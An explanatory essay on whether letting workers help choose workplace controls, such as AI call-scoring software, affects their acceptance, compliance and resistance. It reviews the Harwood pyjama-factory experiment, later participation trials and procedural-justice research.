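# Worker participation in choosing workplace technology controls: effects on compliance and resistance

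## What counts as workers choosing the controls they work under?

A workplace control is any measure that monitors, limits or prescribes what people or machines do at work. Older examples are time clocks, locked storerooms and speed limits for forklifts. Newer ones include call-grading software and approval steps that an AI system must pass before it acts. Worker participation means that the people who will work under a control have some influence over decisions about it, ranging from being asked for comments to holding a veto.

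People defend participation on two grounds, which *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) calls instrumental, meaning that it leads to better outcomes, and normative, meaning that it is the right way to treat people affected by a decision. *Worker Participation in Health and Safety Matters*, an article in the encyclopaedia of the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO), appeals to both. It lists a right to take part in decisions about one's working life alongside the claim that involvement motivates employees to cooperate. Only the claim about cooperation depends on data, and it is easy to test badly because "control", "participation" and "cooperation" each cover several things, any of which can occur without the others.

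Suppose a call centre where supervisors used to listen to a sample of calls buys software that records every call, analyses what the agent says and scores the call. The scores feed into bonuses. This case is invented but ordinary. Social Europe's *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* reports a survey of more than 700 British call-centre workers in November 2025, in which 81.3 per cent of agents in telecoms and finance worked under constant voice recording. Union representatives told the researchers that sentiment-related scores could affect variable pay by up to 40 per cent. *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026), which relays reporting by The Guardian, describes a system built on an OpenAI model that assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and sends managers a pass or a fail.

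### Whom a control protects

Monitoring means collecting data on what workers do, usually electronically. The scoring software is monitoring, and it mainly serves the employer, who learns which agents follow the script and which lose customers. Containment means limiting what a system or its users can reach or do. In the same call centre, an agent may be able to open only the file of the customer on the line, and the software may need a supervisor's approval before it issues a refund. Such limits protect the employer's money and data, as well as customers, who are third parties to the employment relationship. Safety rules prescribe how to work so that nobody gets hurt. For example, a cap on headset volume protects the agent wearing the headset.

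These differences determine what a worker gains by complying. An agent who helps set the volume cap is protecting her own hearing, while one who helps set the scoring criteria is shaping a tool that may cut her bonus. The ILO Encyclopaedia says that employers and unions are probably more ready to collaborate on health and safety than on any other subject. Good results from participation in safety rules therefore come from an area where both sides are unusually willing to cooperate, and further evidence is needed to show that they apply to monitoring.

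One control can also serve several purposes. The Co-op describes its system as support for staff and as quality assurance that helps clients get expert guidance. The Guardian reports that the firm also uses it to boost sales. A worker who tells a researcher that she dislikes the software may object to the sales pressure but not the quality checks.

### From notice to co-determination

The weakest arrangement is notice, in which the employer tells workers about a control before introducing it. Workers have no influence, so this is not strictly participation, but it is the baseline for judging the other arrangements. In consultation, the employer hears workers' views and then decides. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, worker representatives can also expect management to justify its position where the two sides disagree. In joint design, workers or their representatives develop the control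 with managers. For example, call-centre agents might help write the criteria for scoring calls and test them on old calls. Under co-determination, the employer cannot lawfully act without the agreement of worker representatives or a ruling that replaces it. German works councils, which employees elect to represent them at their workplace, have this right over monitoring technology.

The Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority's *Working Environment Act* covers most of this range. An employer who plans a control measure must give the affected employees notice of its purpose, practical consequences and probable duration. The employer must also consult elected representatives as early as possible about the need for the measure, its design and its implementation. The Act goes further for systems used to plan and perform work, requiring that employees and their representatives take part in designing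 them.

The strongest powers in the Act concern danger. A working environment committee, on which employer and employees have equal numbers, can order the employer to take concrete measures it considers necessary to protect life or health. An employer who finds this impossible must take the matter to the Labour Inspection Authority. A safety representative who sees immediate danger that nothing else can avert may halt the work until the Authority has ruled. These powers to impose protection are not quite a veto over the employer's own controls. Norwegian agents could be entitled to a thorough discussion of the scoring software, and the employer could still introduce it over their objections if it had an objective justification and the software put no undue strain on them. Because the degree of participation varies with the kind of control, a comparison of "more" with "less" participation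 across Norwegian workplaces could easily turn out to be a comparison of safety rules with surveillance.

Joint design is also hard to place between consultation and co-determination, because it describes how much of the work participants do, while co-determination describes who can stop the decision. Agents may spend months on criteria that management then overrules, and a works council may approve a system that no agent has tried. Scales also differ in what they rank highest. Delgado and colleagues order participation from consulting through including and collaborating to owning, where participants shape the procedure as well as the result. The *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) places partnering above consulting, and empowering above both, according to how far people control the agenda and the decisions. Two studies that both report "high" participation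 may therefore have examined quite different arrangements.

### A say over whether, and a say over how

Much of what workers can influence depends on when employers consult them. European Union law on workplace safety requires consultation "in advance and in good time", which, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia, means early enough for workers to make proposals. In many of the British call centres that Social Europe describes, employers consulted workers only after deciding to adopt AI. That left workers a say only in how the software would work, and even then their representatives had little influence over pay or discipline.

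The same pattern appears in research projects presented as participatory. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 AI design projects, and participants could influence the user interface in all of them. In eight, they could also comment on the model itself, such as its features or decision thresholds. They could not rule out AI in any of the projects. The sample partly explains this last finding, since the review collected papers about designing AI systems, and a project whose participants had rejected AI is unlikely to have produced one. But the 12 researchers the team interviewed also said that often only the manner of deployment was open to discussion.

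In the call centre, the "whether" question is whether software should score calls at all. The "how" questions include which criteria count, who sees the scores, how an agent can contest one, and whether a low score can cost her money. The "how" questions can matter as much as the "whether" question, because workers with enough influence over them may be able to remove most of what they feared. McMaster University's DeGroote School of Business describes union agreements that restrict managers from using performance data to discipline workers, and one that forbids keyword searches of calls. The software stays in place under such an agreement, but an agent works under a different control if her scores cannot lead to discipline.

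### Speaking for oneself or through a representative

Participation is direct when workers speak for themselves in a meeting, survey or design group, and representative when a union officer, safety representative or works council speaks for them. The Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority's *Regulations concerning Organisation, Management and Employee Participation* list employees, safety representatives and employee representatives together in the rules on preventive measures.

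Direct participation and representation could affect behaviour by different means. An agent who argued for a scoring criterion knows why it is there and may feel some responsibility for it. An agent whose union negotiated the same criterion gains better terms, but may first hear of the criterion in an email. The Harwood experiment, a study in an American pyjama factory in the 1940s, tried both routes. Legal rights can make representatives independent of management, an advantage that a staff meeting lacks. However, the ILO Encyclopaedia points out that unions and other representatives are almost absent in small firms.

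Workers' views are also harder to measure when representatives speak for them. Social Europe reports that feelings about the scoring software appeared less negative where workers could more easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it. This finding comes from interviews with union representatives across eight call centres, so it is useful evidence of what representatives see but somewhat weaker evidence of how several thousand agents feel.

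### What participation might change

Acceptance is a favourable attitude to a control, and compliance is doing what the control requires. Resistance is any opposition to a control, including grievances, quitting, strikes and workarounds. A workaround gets the job done in a way that departs from the prescribed rule or system. The stated purpose of many controls is to prevent harm, which is the outcome researchers find hardest to observe.

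| Outcome | How to measure it in the call centre | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Surveys and interviews on whether the scoring is fair or useful | The unhappiest agents may have left before the survey |
| Grievances | Formal complaints and requests to review a score | An easier complaints procedure raises the count |
| Quitting | Resignations per 100 agents a year, without dismissals | Pay and the local job market also move it |
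| Compliance | Share of calls that contain the required steps | Logs hold only what the software can detect |
| Workarounds | Observation, confidential interviews, odd patterns in logs | Workers hide them from anyone who could punish them |
| Harm prevented | Wrong advice, customer losses, injuries, data leaks | Serious harm is rare, and honest reporting raises the recorded number |

An agent usually cannot refuse to be recorded, so compliance with monitoring, in the narrow sense, is almost complete on the first day. Agents still vary in whether they do what the score rewards, and whether they do it in substance. If the software looks for phrases of sympathy, an agent can say the phrases and stop listening, and the logs would still show an improvement.

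Two accounts from nurses on the advice lines of Kaiser Permanente, a large American healthcare provider, show why counting the calls that comply with a time norm does not measure patient safety. In CalMatters' *Kaiser nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026), seven current and former nurses describe criticism from managers after calls of more than 15 minutes. One said she wanted to comfort a woman who had just received a terminal diagnosis but kept to the time norm for fear of lowering her monthly score. Another said she broke the norm to protect a suicidal man, staying on the line for more than an hour until police arrived, though she knew the call would hurt her average for weeks. Kaiser disputes the premise and says it does not use average handling time to assess performance. The article cannot show how common such calls are, since it relies on seven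 nurses, one of them a union steward, who spoke as contract talks began.

Similarly, grievances can rise even as workers become more accepting of a control. If agents win the right to have a manager review any low score, requests for review will go up, because there were none before, but the agents may well think better of the system. A researcher who counted those requests as grievances would report growing resistance. Injury figures can mislead in the same way. Norwegian employers must record all injuries at work, but workers who trust the process may report minor ones they once kept to themselves, which makes the workplace look more dangerous in the records.

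### Why firms that involve their staff may differ already

Suppose two call centres install the same scoring software. The first has experienced managers and a stable staff, and it consults its agents beforehand. The second loses a third of its agents every year and announces the software by email. Grievances per 100 agents rise from 10 in the year before the software to 12 a year later in the first centre, and from 25 to 27 in the second. The increase is two in both places, so consultation makes no visible difference. Comparing only the later figures would make it seem to have prevented 15 grievances per 100 agents, but that gap existed before the software was installed.

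Firms choose whether to involve their staff, and whatever leads them to do so may also produce the good results, which creates a selection problem. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, a supportive managerial culture matters more to effective consultation than the existence of statutory rights. Supportive managers probably also train people properly and answer their complaints. The bias can also run the other way. If a firm starts consulting after a strike, its staff are already angry, and a simple comparison would make participation look harmful.

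The main survey evidence on AI at work does not establish whether consulting workers improves their outcomes. The OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace* found worker consultation to be "associated with" better outcomes for workers, based on a survey of over 5,000 workers and over 2,000 employers in seven countries in early 2022. The OECD repeated the survey in 2026 with more than 22,000 workers and 8,000 employers, but a larger sample only makes the size of an association more certain and cannot show whether consultation caused it.

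A law can help, because it gives a say to workers whose employers would not have offered one. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) studied a 1991 Finnish reform that gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. It used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change over time in firms that a law covers with the change in firms that it does not. Labour productivity rose. Voluntary departures did not change, although a well-known theory predicts that workers who can speak up will quit less. Involuntary separations, such as layoffs, fell during the recession of those years.

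VoxEU's *Worker representation, worker welfare and firm performance* reports that workers in only about 15 per cent of the firms covered by the law took up the board representation it offers by default. In 40 per cent, they negotiated something else, such as advisory panels or regular meetings with top management. The study therefore estimates the effect of having a right to a voice in the company, in whatever form, rather than the effect of helping to choose a particular control.

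An experiment can come closer to that. Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, brought together workers, managers and works council representatives in three German manufacturing firms to discuss a simulated system of algorithmic management, meaning software that assigns, directs, evaluates or disciplines workers. They were able to agree on a design that they judged would keep the productivity gains and improve job quality. The researcher arranged the consultation, so it was not simply a habit of well-run firms, though firms that agree to host such a study are hardly typical. The experiment measured acceptance, and a simulation cannot show whether the same workers would follow the system once their pay depended on it.

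## Did the factory experiments show that participation reduces resistance?

Unlike the German manufacturing workers who discussed a simulated system, workers at the Harwood pyjama factory in Marion, Virginia, had pay at stake. In 1947 managers there changed how several groups of workers did their jobs and what they earned for each piece, and gave some groups more say in the change than others. Coch and French (1948), in *Overcoming Resistance to Change*, reported less resistance in the groups that participated more. Their paper became one of the most heavily cited in management research, and Warrick (2025) still presents it as the first major study of resistance to change.

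In the experiment, workers who received a vivid explanation, training and a say in the change resisted it less than workers who were only told about it. It is much harder to tell whether having a say caused the difference. A later trial in Norway found no gain in output.

### Harwood before 1947

Harwood was a family firm run for almost 40 years by Alfred Marrow, who had a doctorate in psychology. Marrow was a friend of Kurt Lewin, a social psychologist who believed that democratic leadership was more efficient than autocratic leadership. The Marion plant opened in 1939 and soon had low output and high staff turnover, so Marrow asked Lewin for help. Lewin recruited two psychologists who had worked for him, first Alex Bavelas and later John French, and they ran a long series of experiments in the factory (Burnes, 2019, *The Role of Alfred J Marrow and the Harwood Manufacturing Corporation*).

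The early results were less stable than their reputation suggests. From December 1942 to August 1943, Bavelas had workers decide as a group how much to produce, and Lewin announced a substantial and permanent rise in production. Desmond and Wilson (2018) report in *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change* that production at the plant had fallen quite steeply by February 1944. French then repeated the experiment and got "very different" results. He blamed his own difficulty in learning to lead democratically, and wrote that results improved as his skill did. If he was right, the results of a participation trial depend partly on the skill of whoever runs the meetings.

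The figures for the whole company are also weak evidence. Burnes repeats a 1948 New York Times report that productivity had risen by 20 per cent and labour turnover had fallen by 65 per cent. The report does not compare these results with those of a similar factory without participation, and other things had changed too. For example, output rose after Marrow hired skilled workers whom another factory had laid off. The 1947 experiment was a better test because it compared groups within one plant.

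### How managers introduced the change

By 1947 French was a consultant to the plant and Lester Coch was its personnel manager. Harwood often moved workers to new tasks, and afterward productivity tended to fall and more people quit. The two men wanted to know whether introducing changes differently would avoid this. According to Desmond and Wilson, the experiment lasted 167 days and probably began in late June 1947.

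The changes to the work were small. Learn2Reinvent's blog post *What One Pajama Factory Story Can Teach Us About Resistance to Change* (2019) gives the example of folding pyjamas into a box instead of onto a flat piece of cardboard. But even a trivial change of method could affect a worker's wages, because workers earned a piece rate, a fixed sum for each unit they finished, and the change came with a new rate.

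The control group consisted of 18 hand pressers. Managers redesigned their job and set the new rate, then called them into the office and told them that competition made the change necessary. The pressers could ask questions, but managers had already made the decision. Harwood normally introduced changes this way.

Thirteen pyjama folders received more detailed information and nominated representatives, who helped to design the new job and set the new rate. In two smaller groups of 8 and 7 workers, everyone took part. Hotelleriejobs' *How to Deal With Resistance to Change*, a reposted management article, describes how this worked. Staff demonstrated why the company had to cut costs, and the group agreed that some savings were possible. The workers then discussed how to improve the method and which operations to drop. They all trained in the chosen method, and time-study staff observed each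 of them to set the new piece rate.

In a dramatic demonstration, managers asked the workers to compare two garments and said that one had sold in 1946 for twice the price of its counterpart in 1947. They told the pressers only about competitive pressure.

Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen (2017) argue in *Participation and Social Engineering in Early Organizational Action Research* that even with full participation, workers chose only the means, while management and the researchers had already fixed the goal. Workers could help decide how to do the new job, but they could not keep the old one. Desmond and Wilson also find no indication that managers would have changed their aims if a group had voted for a lower production target.

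### Output, grievances and quits

| Group | Part in the change | Output afterwards | Conflict and quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 pressers | Heard the decision and could ask questions | About two-thirds of the old level for 30 days | Open hostility, grievances over the rate, 3 quits in 40 days |
| 13 folders | Chose representatives who helped design the job and set the rate | Between the pressers and the full-participation groups | Less than among the pressers |
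| Groups of 8 and 7 | Everyone helped design the job and set the rate | About 15 per cent above the old level | Least of all |
| 13 of the original pressers, ten weeks or so later | Everyone took part in a new change | Quickly reached the target | A dispute over seniority, which a meeting resolved |

The pressers resisted almost from the start. They were hostile to the supervisor and the methods engineer, held down their output and filed grievances over the piece rate. Managers checked the rate and judged it "a little loose", meaning slightly generous to the workers. The output figure for this group comes from Learn2Reinvent, a weak source for a number, but Desmond and Wilson confirm that the pressers restricted production. After 32 days management broke up the group and scattered its members across the factory.

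The 15 per cent figure comes from a 1950 summary by French, which Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen quote. French wrote that productivity after the change was proportional to the degree of participation, and that aggression towards management and turnover were lower where participation was greater. This ranks the folders in the middle but does not show how large the gaps were.

Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen doubt that less aggression and fewer departures meant that workers were more satisfied. Workers may have kept their criticism to themselves because they suspected that the researchers would report it to top management. That suspicion would have been reasonable, since Coch was the personnel manager. A shortage of other jobs nearby may also have kept workers from leaving, but it cannot explain why pressers left and others stayed, since all of them faced the same job market.

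### How much three resignations can prove

The four groups had 46 members, with 18 pressers in the control group and 28 people in the groups with a say. If three people were going to quit whatever managers did, and any three of the 46 were equally likely to be those three, all of them would be from the control group about 5 per cent of the time (816 of 15,180 possible combinations, or 0.054).

That calculation assumes that none of the other 28 left. If one of them did, there would be four leavers, and the probability that at least three of them were pressers would be about 16 per cent. The result is fragile because a single resignation could change it this much.

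Even the 5 per cent overstates the evidence, because it is calculated as if the 46 workers were separate cases. Managers assigned whole groups to each treatment. The pressers did the same job, talked to each other every day and shared habits about how hard to work, so one resignation could easily have prompted another. Counting four cases, one for each group, is more realistic. If one group was bound to have the most resignations for reasons unrelated to the treatment, choosing the control group by lot would have picked that group one time in four.

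The pressers may also have been an unusual group from the start. Desmond and Wilson identify them with a group of pressers whom Lewin had singled out for their strong "we-feeling", his term for loyalty to the work group. Those pressers had an informal ceiling of 50 units and turned on a colleague who produced too much. When the group broke up, her output reached 92. Lewin died in February 1947, so he must have been describing behaviour from before the experiment. If the identification is right, the group that was given no say had the strongest record of holding down output before the experiment began.

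The three resignations were counted over the first 40 days, but managers dispersed the pressers after 32. Anyone who left in the last eight of those days may have been reacting to the dispersal.

Output is better evidence than resignations, because every worker contributes to it every day. The gap between output at two-thirds of the old level and output 15 per cent above it is also too wide to dismiss as ordinary variation, but participation is only one possible cause.

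### What else differed between the groups

*The Coch and French Study* (Bartlem and Locke, 1981) lists other differences that could have produced the result: the explanation workers received, the time study, the training, the supply of work and the size of the groups.

The explanation is the most obvious of these. A worker who believes that the price of her product has halved has a reason to accept cheaper methods, whether or not anyone asks for her opinion. The groups with a say saw the two garments but the pressers did not, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of being informed from the effect of being involved, though later experiments do.

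Time study means timing workers at a task to set its rate. Every member of the two full-participation groups was timed on the new job, whereas managers had already set the pressers' rate when they announced it. A worker who has helped to produce the timings has reason to believe she can earn a decent wage at the resulting rate. She can also work slowly while being observed to get an easier rate. In either case, she might cooperate because of the rate, and a manager who offered the same rate without discussion might have had the same success.

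A worker has to learn a changed job before she can do it quickly, so if the full-participation groups had better training, they would have recovered faster even with the same attitude to the change. Output also depends on the supply of work, since a presser cannot finish garments she has not received. If one group ran short of material, its output would drop whether or not its members resisted the change.

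The groups with more participation were also smaller. The group with no say had 18 members, the group with representatives had 13, and the groups in which everyone took part had 8 and 7. A supervisor can give more attention to each person in a small group. A large group may also find it easier to maintain a common limit on output, because a worker who slows down is joined by more coworkers.

Paul Lawrence, whose critique Desmond and Wilson cite, emphasised respect. In his view, managers treated the pressers as if they were not the skilled operators they thought they were and needed an outsider to show them how to do the job properly. Respect is close to participation but not identical to it, since managers could show respect for a worker's skill and still make the decision themselves, or hold a meeting that left her feeling stupid.

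### What the pressers' second trial answers

Two and a half months after the first trial, managers brought 13 of the original 18 pressers back together and moved them to another pressing job of comparable difficulty. This time everyone helped plan the change, and the group quickly reached the efficiency managers wanted.

This is the best evidence in the study. The same people had behaved quite differently a few months earlier, which counts strongly against the idea that pressers were simply difficult people or that changes to pressing jobs always went badly. The evidence also supports the reading in *Understanding Resistance to Change* (Burnes, 2015), which stresses Coch and French's claim that resistance comes from the context of a change and not from the individual.

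The second trial also partly answers the objection about group size. Its group of 13 was smaller than the group of 18, but it was nearly twice the size of the group of 7 and the same size as the folders' group. Evidently, a group did not have to be very small to get a good result.

The experiment with the pressers does not resolve the objections about explanation, time study or training, because the pressers received the full-participation treatment as a package, and in the earlier groups that package had included all three. It also cannot rule out differences in work supply without a record of how much material each group had.

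The comparison also has problems. The three pressers who quit were probably among the unhappiest, and two others are unaccounted for, so the second group may have been easier to work with. In a 1977 critique in *Human Relations*, Gardiner argued that the pressers would have seen the break-up of their group as a punishment. If so, they came to the second trial knowing what had happened the last time they resisted, and their output could have reflected fear of another dispersal rather than enthusiasm.

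The union also had a part in the second trial. The pressers were anxious about their seniority, and their elected delegate met with the union's business agent and a management representative to settle the matter. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to ordinary representation.

### The union's account

Harwood's workers voted in 1946 to join the International Ladies' Garment Workers' Union, and an agreement of 31 December 1946 authorised the union to negotiate their piece rates. About six months later, managers were changing piece rates in meetings with small groups of workers.

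People close to the events disagreed about whether the union knew about the experiment. Desmond and Wilson reconstruct the dispute mainly from a 1966 exchange in the magazine *Trans-Action*. William Gomberg, of the union's engineering section, wrote that the union neither knew of the experiment nor cooperated in it. Warren Bennis, a management scholar who defended the Harwood work, wrote that the union had completely supported it. Marrow said that the company had not announced the research and had run it as part of normal plant procedure, but he also called it improbable that nobody had told the union. His admission that the research was not announced makes Bennis's account hard to believe, though it does not prove Gomberg's.

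According to Desmond and Wilson, an early draft of the paper said that a strong union represented the workers. The published version mentions the union only once, in connection with the seniority dispute.

Workers also stopped work, and Gomberg and Marrow gave incompatible accounts of the stoppage. Gomberg said it grew out of the conflict over rates. The union's representative at Marion complained that Coch had insulted her when she brought him grievances. Gomberg then visited the plant, where Coch showed him psychological charts and interpreted the workers' low output as aggression. The two sides settled the rate dispute, but tension kept growing until the workers stopped work. Gomberg added that they had elected an aggressive shop steward who attacked the plant's managers and the union's officers. In his view, the officers had at first been too statesmanlike about methods they did not fully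 understand.

Marrow described a much less dramatic event, in which a small group of workers walked out without authorisation to protest against a local union official, and the union dealt with it as an internal matter. In 1988, Michael Rose also traced the strike to a union dispute, but said that many workers had joined the strike, including members of the groups whose jobs had changed.

If Rose is right about who took part and Gomberg is right about the cause, workers who had helped design their jobs still went on strike in a conflict that began with piece rates. The figures on output and resignations would then leave out the most serious resistance at the plant. If Marrow is right, the strike has little bearing on the experiment. Gomberg and Marrow both had reputations to protect and were writing almost 20 years later, so neither account should be treated as settled.

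The story about the two garments is also doubtful. Desmond and Wilson note that American consumer prices rose by 17 per cent between June 1946 and March 1947, and they find no evidence of a general fall in prices, let alone a halving. They concede that nightwear may have sold less well than other goods. A general price index also can't be used to find the price of a particular garment, so the story could be true of the ones that managers chose to show. Still, a union official who knew the industry could have questioned it, while a line worker in a group meeting had little to check it against.

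If the workers cooperated because of a misleading story about prices, the effect might have disappeared once they found out. The experiment would then also be a poor model for any employer who has to deal with the same staff the following year.

The union's account also changes the meaning of "resistance". The researchers saw pressers who held down output as resisting change. Desmond and Wilson, drawing on Gomberg, suggest that the pressers were protecting themselves against "stretchout", the practice of getting more work out of people without paying them more. They report that pay did not rise in step with output in the groups that took part. On this reading, a drop in grievances is good for the employer, but it may only mean that the workers had accepted a worse deal without their negotiator present.

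### The Norwegian factory

French continued to test participation after the first Harwood experiments, now in unionised plants and with the unions fully informed. In 1958 he led a reorganisation of Harwood's Marion plants that involved all 1,000 employees. Burnes reports that it significantly improved competitiveness and profitability. However, because everyone was involved, there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without participation.

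*An Experiment on Participation in a Norwegian Factory* (French, Israel and Ås, 1960) studied nine groups of four workers in a footwear factory that was introducing new products. Five groups had a say in which products they would make, and some of them also had a say in how to divide the work and organise training. The other four served as comparison groups and went through the change in the usual way.

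Output did not differ between the groups with a say and those without one. Attitudes improved somewhat, mainly among workers who thought it legitimate for workers to have that kind of influence.

Nine groups make a sounder comparison than four, but they are still few, and a modest effect on output could have gone unnoticed. Workers also had less say than at Harwood. Helping to choose which shoes her group will make gives a worker less influence over her earnings than helping to set her piece rate, so there was less reason to expect a large change in how hard she worked. The two experiments are therefore compatible with each other, but not with the general claim that giving workers some part in a decision will raise output. Desmond and Wilson suggest that the later trials received much less attention than the original, perhaps because they were less successful, which would help explain why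 that claim has lasted.

The finding on legitimacy suggests why the same invitation can have different effects in different workplaces. Workers who expect a union to negotiate for them may see a meeting with the supervisor as a way to bypass the union. Others may regard the allocation of work as the manager's job and wonder why they are being asked to do it. In the Norwegian factory, even the workers who welcomed their say did not produce more, although their acceptance improved.

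## Is it the say that matters, or the explanation that comes with it?

The Harwood experiment could not separate the effect of having a say from the effect of hearing the reasons. Later researchers separated them by giving people a say without much explanation, or an explanation without a say. They found that a good explanation often increases commitment as much as having a say does. Having a say by itself still makes a decision seem fairer, and it can improve how people do complicated work.

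### Four routes from a say to compliance

Suppose managers at the call centre want its software to score agents for sympathy, and they ask the agents about it first. The agents might then follow the scoring rules more closely for any of four reasons.

One way a say could matter is through workers' knowledge of the job. Agents may know that a caller reporting a death finds stock phrases of sympathy insulting. If they get a criterion that calls for those phrases rewritten, the control fits the work better and agents have less reason to get around it.

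Agents might instead use their influence to get a better deal, for example a rule that a low score cannot reduce anyone's bonus. They would then comply because the control harms them less, even if it is no better at measuring sympathy.

An agent whose manager listens carefully may also conclude that the firm respects her judgement, and cooperate in return even if it doesn't adopt her suggestion. Finally, agents learn the reasons for the scoring at a meeting about it. An agent who hears that customers have complained about rudeness may see the point of the scores and accept them.

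These routes make different predictions about what happens when workers are heard but change nothing.

| Route | Workers are heard, but nothing changes | Workers get the reasons, but no say |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | No gain, because the control is the same | No gain |
| A better deal | No gain, and possibly anger | No gain |
| Respect | A gain, if workers believe someone listened | A gain only from a considerate manner |
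| Reasons | A gain only if the meeting conveyed the reasons | The full gain |

In practice, a consultation can work through all four at once. The difference matters to both employers and workers because knowledge and a better deal require the employer to change something, while respect and reasons do not. A firm that can get cooperation by listening politely has less need to offer workers anything else.

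### What procedural justice theory adds

Research on procedural justice, or how fair people think the process behind a decision was, began with legal disputes. In 1975 John Thibaut and Laurens Walker distinguished two kinds of input. As Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) explain, process control is how far people may present evidence on their own behalf before a decision, and decision control is whether they have any say in the decision itself. Consultation gives workers process control, and co-determination also gives their representatives a share of decision control.

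Thibaut and Walker thought people valued process control because it made a favourable decision more likely. On this account, a litigant wants to present her evidence because it helps her win. If that were the whole explanation, people would place no value on a chance to speak after the judge had ruled.

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed a second explanation in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). People also treat a procedure as a sign of their standing in a group, and an authority that listens shows them that they count. On this account, having a say can have some value even when the outcome is settled. Both explanations can be true, and an experimenter can tell them apart by asking for people's opinions when it is too late to affect the decision.

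### Voice after the decision

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley had students draw up class schedules, and the experimenter set a goal for how many to produce. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal. Others could comment only afterward, when they could no longer change it. A third group had no chance to comment.

The students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest. Those who spoke afterwards rated it less fair, but still fairer than the students who had no voice did. Comments made afterwards came too late to improve the goal or make it easier, so neither knowledge nor a better deal can explain why they raised the ratings, and respect is the most natural explanation.

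The further advantage of speaking beforehand suggests that people also care about the chance of influence. But some of the gap between the two voice groups may be due to respect, because asking for someone's opinion in time to use it is also more respectful than asking when it is too late.

Fairness ratings are closer to a measure of acceptance than of compliance, because a student can consider a procedure fair and still do little work. The students also dealt with the experimenter only once. An agent who comments on the scoring rules every quarter will learn whether her comments have any effect, and the experiment could not test how fair she would consider the procedure by then.

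### Two opponents test the explanation

In the 1980s Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, two psychologists who studied goal setting, kept getting opposite results. According to *It was science at its best*, a look back by the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), Latham argued that taking part in setting a goal made no substantial difference to people's commitment or performance. Erez argued that people who accepted a goal after discussing it in a group performed better. Both had earlier studies to support them.

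Latham and Erez agreed to settle the matter with experiments they would design together, with Edwin Locke as mediator. Each searched the other's studies for differences in procedure that might explain their conflicting results. *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists* (Latham, Erez and Locke, 1988) reports the four experiments that followed.

The most important difference between Erez's and Latham's studies turned out to be how the experimenter assigned goals to people who had no say. In Erez's studies, the experimenter simply told participants what to achieve. In Latham's, the experimenter also gave a reason for the goal and spoke supportively, a style the researchers called "tell and sell". In the joint experiments, people who were curtly assigned a goal performed worse than people who had helped set theirs, but people who were given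 a reason for their assigned goal performed about as well as those who had helped set theirs.

Erez and Latham were both right about their own studies, since participation beat assigned goals in hers but not in his. A researcher who compares consultation with a terse order will find a large benefit from participation, but much of that benefit may disappear if the order comes with a decent explanation. The pressers at Harwood got something between a terse order and a well-explained one.

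This result has two limits. "Tell and sell" combines a reason with a supportive manner, so it is unclear which of them produced the effect. The participants were also students doing simple tasks. A student can shrug off a goal she dislikes for an afternoon's brainstorming, but an agent whose rent depends on her score may want more than a good reason before she accepts one.

Goal-setting studies also prevent participants from getting a better deal. If participants could negotiate easier goals, comparing them with people assigned goals would be unfair, so researchers usually keep the difficulty the same, often by assigning one person the goal that another helped to set. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of having a say, but it cannot show how much compliance an employer would gain by making concessions. A union negotiator would probably consider winning concessions the main reason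 to participate.

A later experiment found a benefit of participation that explanation could not replace. In *Cognitive and Motivational Effects of Participation* (1994), Latham, Winters and Locke gave people a complex task and separately varied whether they helped set the goal and whether they helped work out a strategy for reaching it. Helping to set the goal made no difference, but helping with the strategy improved performance, which the researchers traced to better strategies and greater confidence in being able to do the task. This is the knowledge route, and it depends on the task being hard enough that people have something to learn from each other. An agent who helps decide how to handle bereaved callers could improve a scoring rule, but she may have little beyond her opinion to contribute on how many calls she should answer in an hour.

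### Explaining a ban that nobody could vote on

Greenberg (1994), in *Using Socially Fair Treatment to Promote Acceptance of a Work-Site Smoking Ban*, tested the two parts of "tell and sell" separately in a workplace. A company was about to ban smoking at work, and 732 clerical workers heard the announcement. Some got a thorough explanation of why the ban was necessary, while others got little information. Independently of how much information they gave, some speakers showed much more concern than others about how the ban would affect people personally. The workers filled in a questionnaire immediately afterwards.

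Workers were more accepting of the ban when the announcement gave thorough information and when it showed concern for them, and the two together increased acceptance more than either alone. No version of the announcement gave workers influence over the ban, so the differences could not be explained by workers using their knowledge to improve it or by their getting a better deal.

The effect depended on how much people smoked. Heavy smokers accepted the ban least, but their acceptance rose most when they heard a thorough explanation from someone who acknowledged the burden the ban would put on them. Non-smokers' acceptance did not depend on how it was announced. This fits Brockner and Wiesenfeld's finding, across 45 samples, that the fairness of a procedure affects people's reactions more when the outcome is bad for them. Averaging survey results over all staff could therefore hide most of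 an explanation's effect, because many staff lose nothing from the change.

Smokers and non-smokers alike recognised that a thorough and considerate announcement was procedurally fairer, but it did not make non-smokers any more favourable to the ban. Perceived fairness can therefore increase without greater acceptance, which is a problem for studies that measure only fairness and assume that acceptance follows.

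The questionnaire also came too early to show whether anyone obeyed. A smoker could agree with the ban in the meeting and still smoke in a stairwell a week later. Rodell and Colquitt (2009) followed another smoking ban for longer. Three months after it took effect, they measured how fairly employees felt they had been treated. Employees who felt treated with more respect also received higher ratings for supporting the ban. Other people gave those ratings, which makes them better evidence than employees' own statements of support, but they do not measure how much employees smoked. Employees who supported the ban from the start may also have been more willing to see their treatment as fair.

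Greenberg's earlier study, *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990), measured theft, which is closer to compliance. A manufacturer temporarily cut pay by 15 per cent at two of its plants. At one, management explained the reasons thoroughly and expressed regret; at the other, it gave a brief, impersonal account. Theft rose in both plants, but less where workers had received the full explanation. Workers had no say in the pay cut at either plant, so the explanation affected behaviour without any participation.

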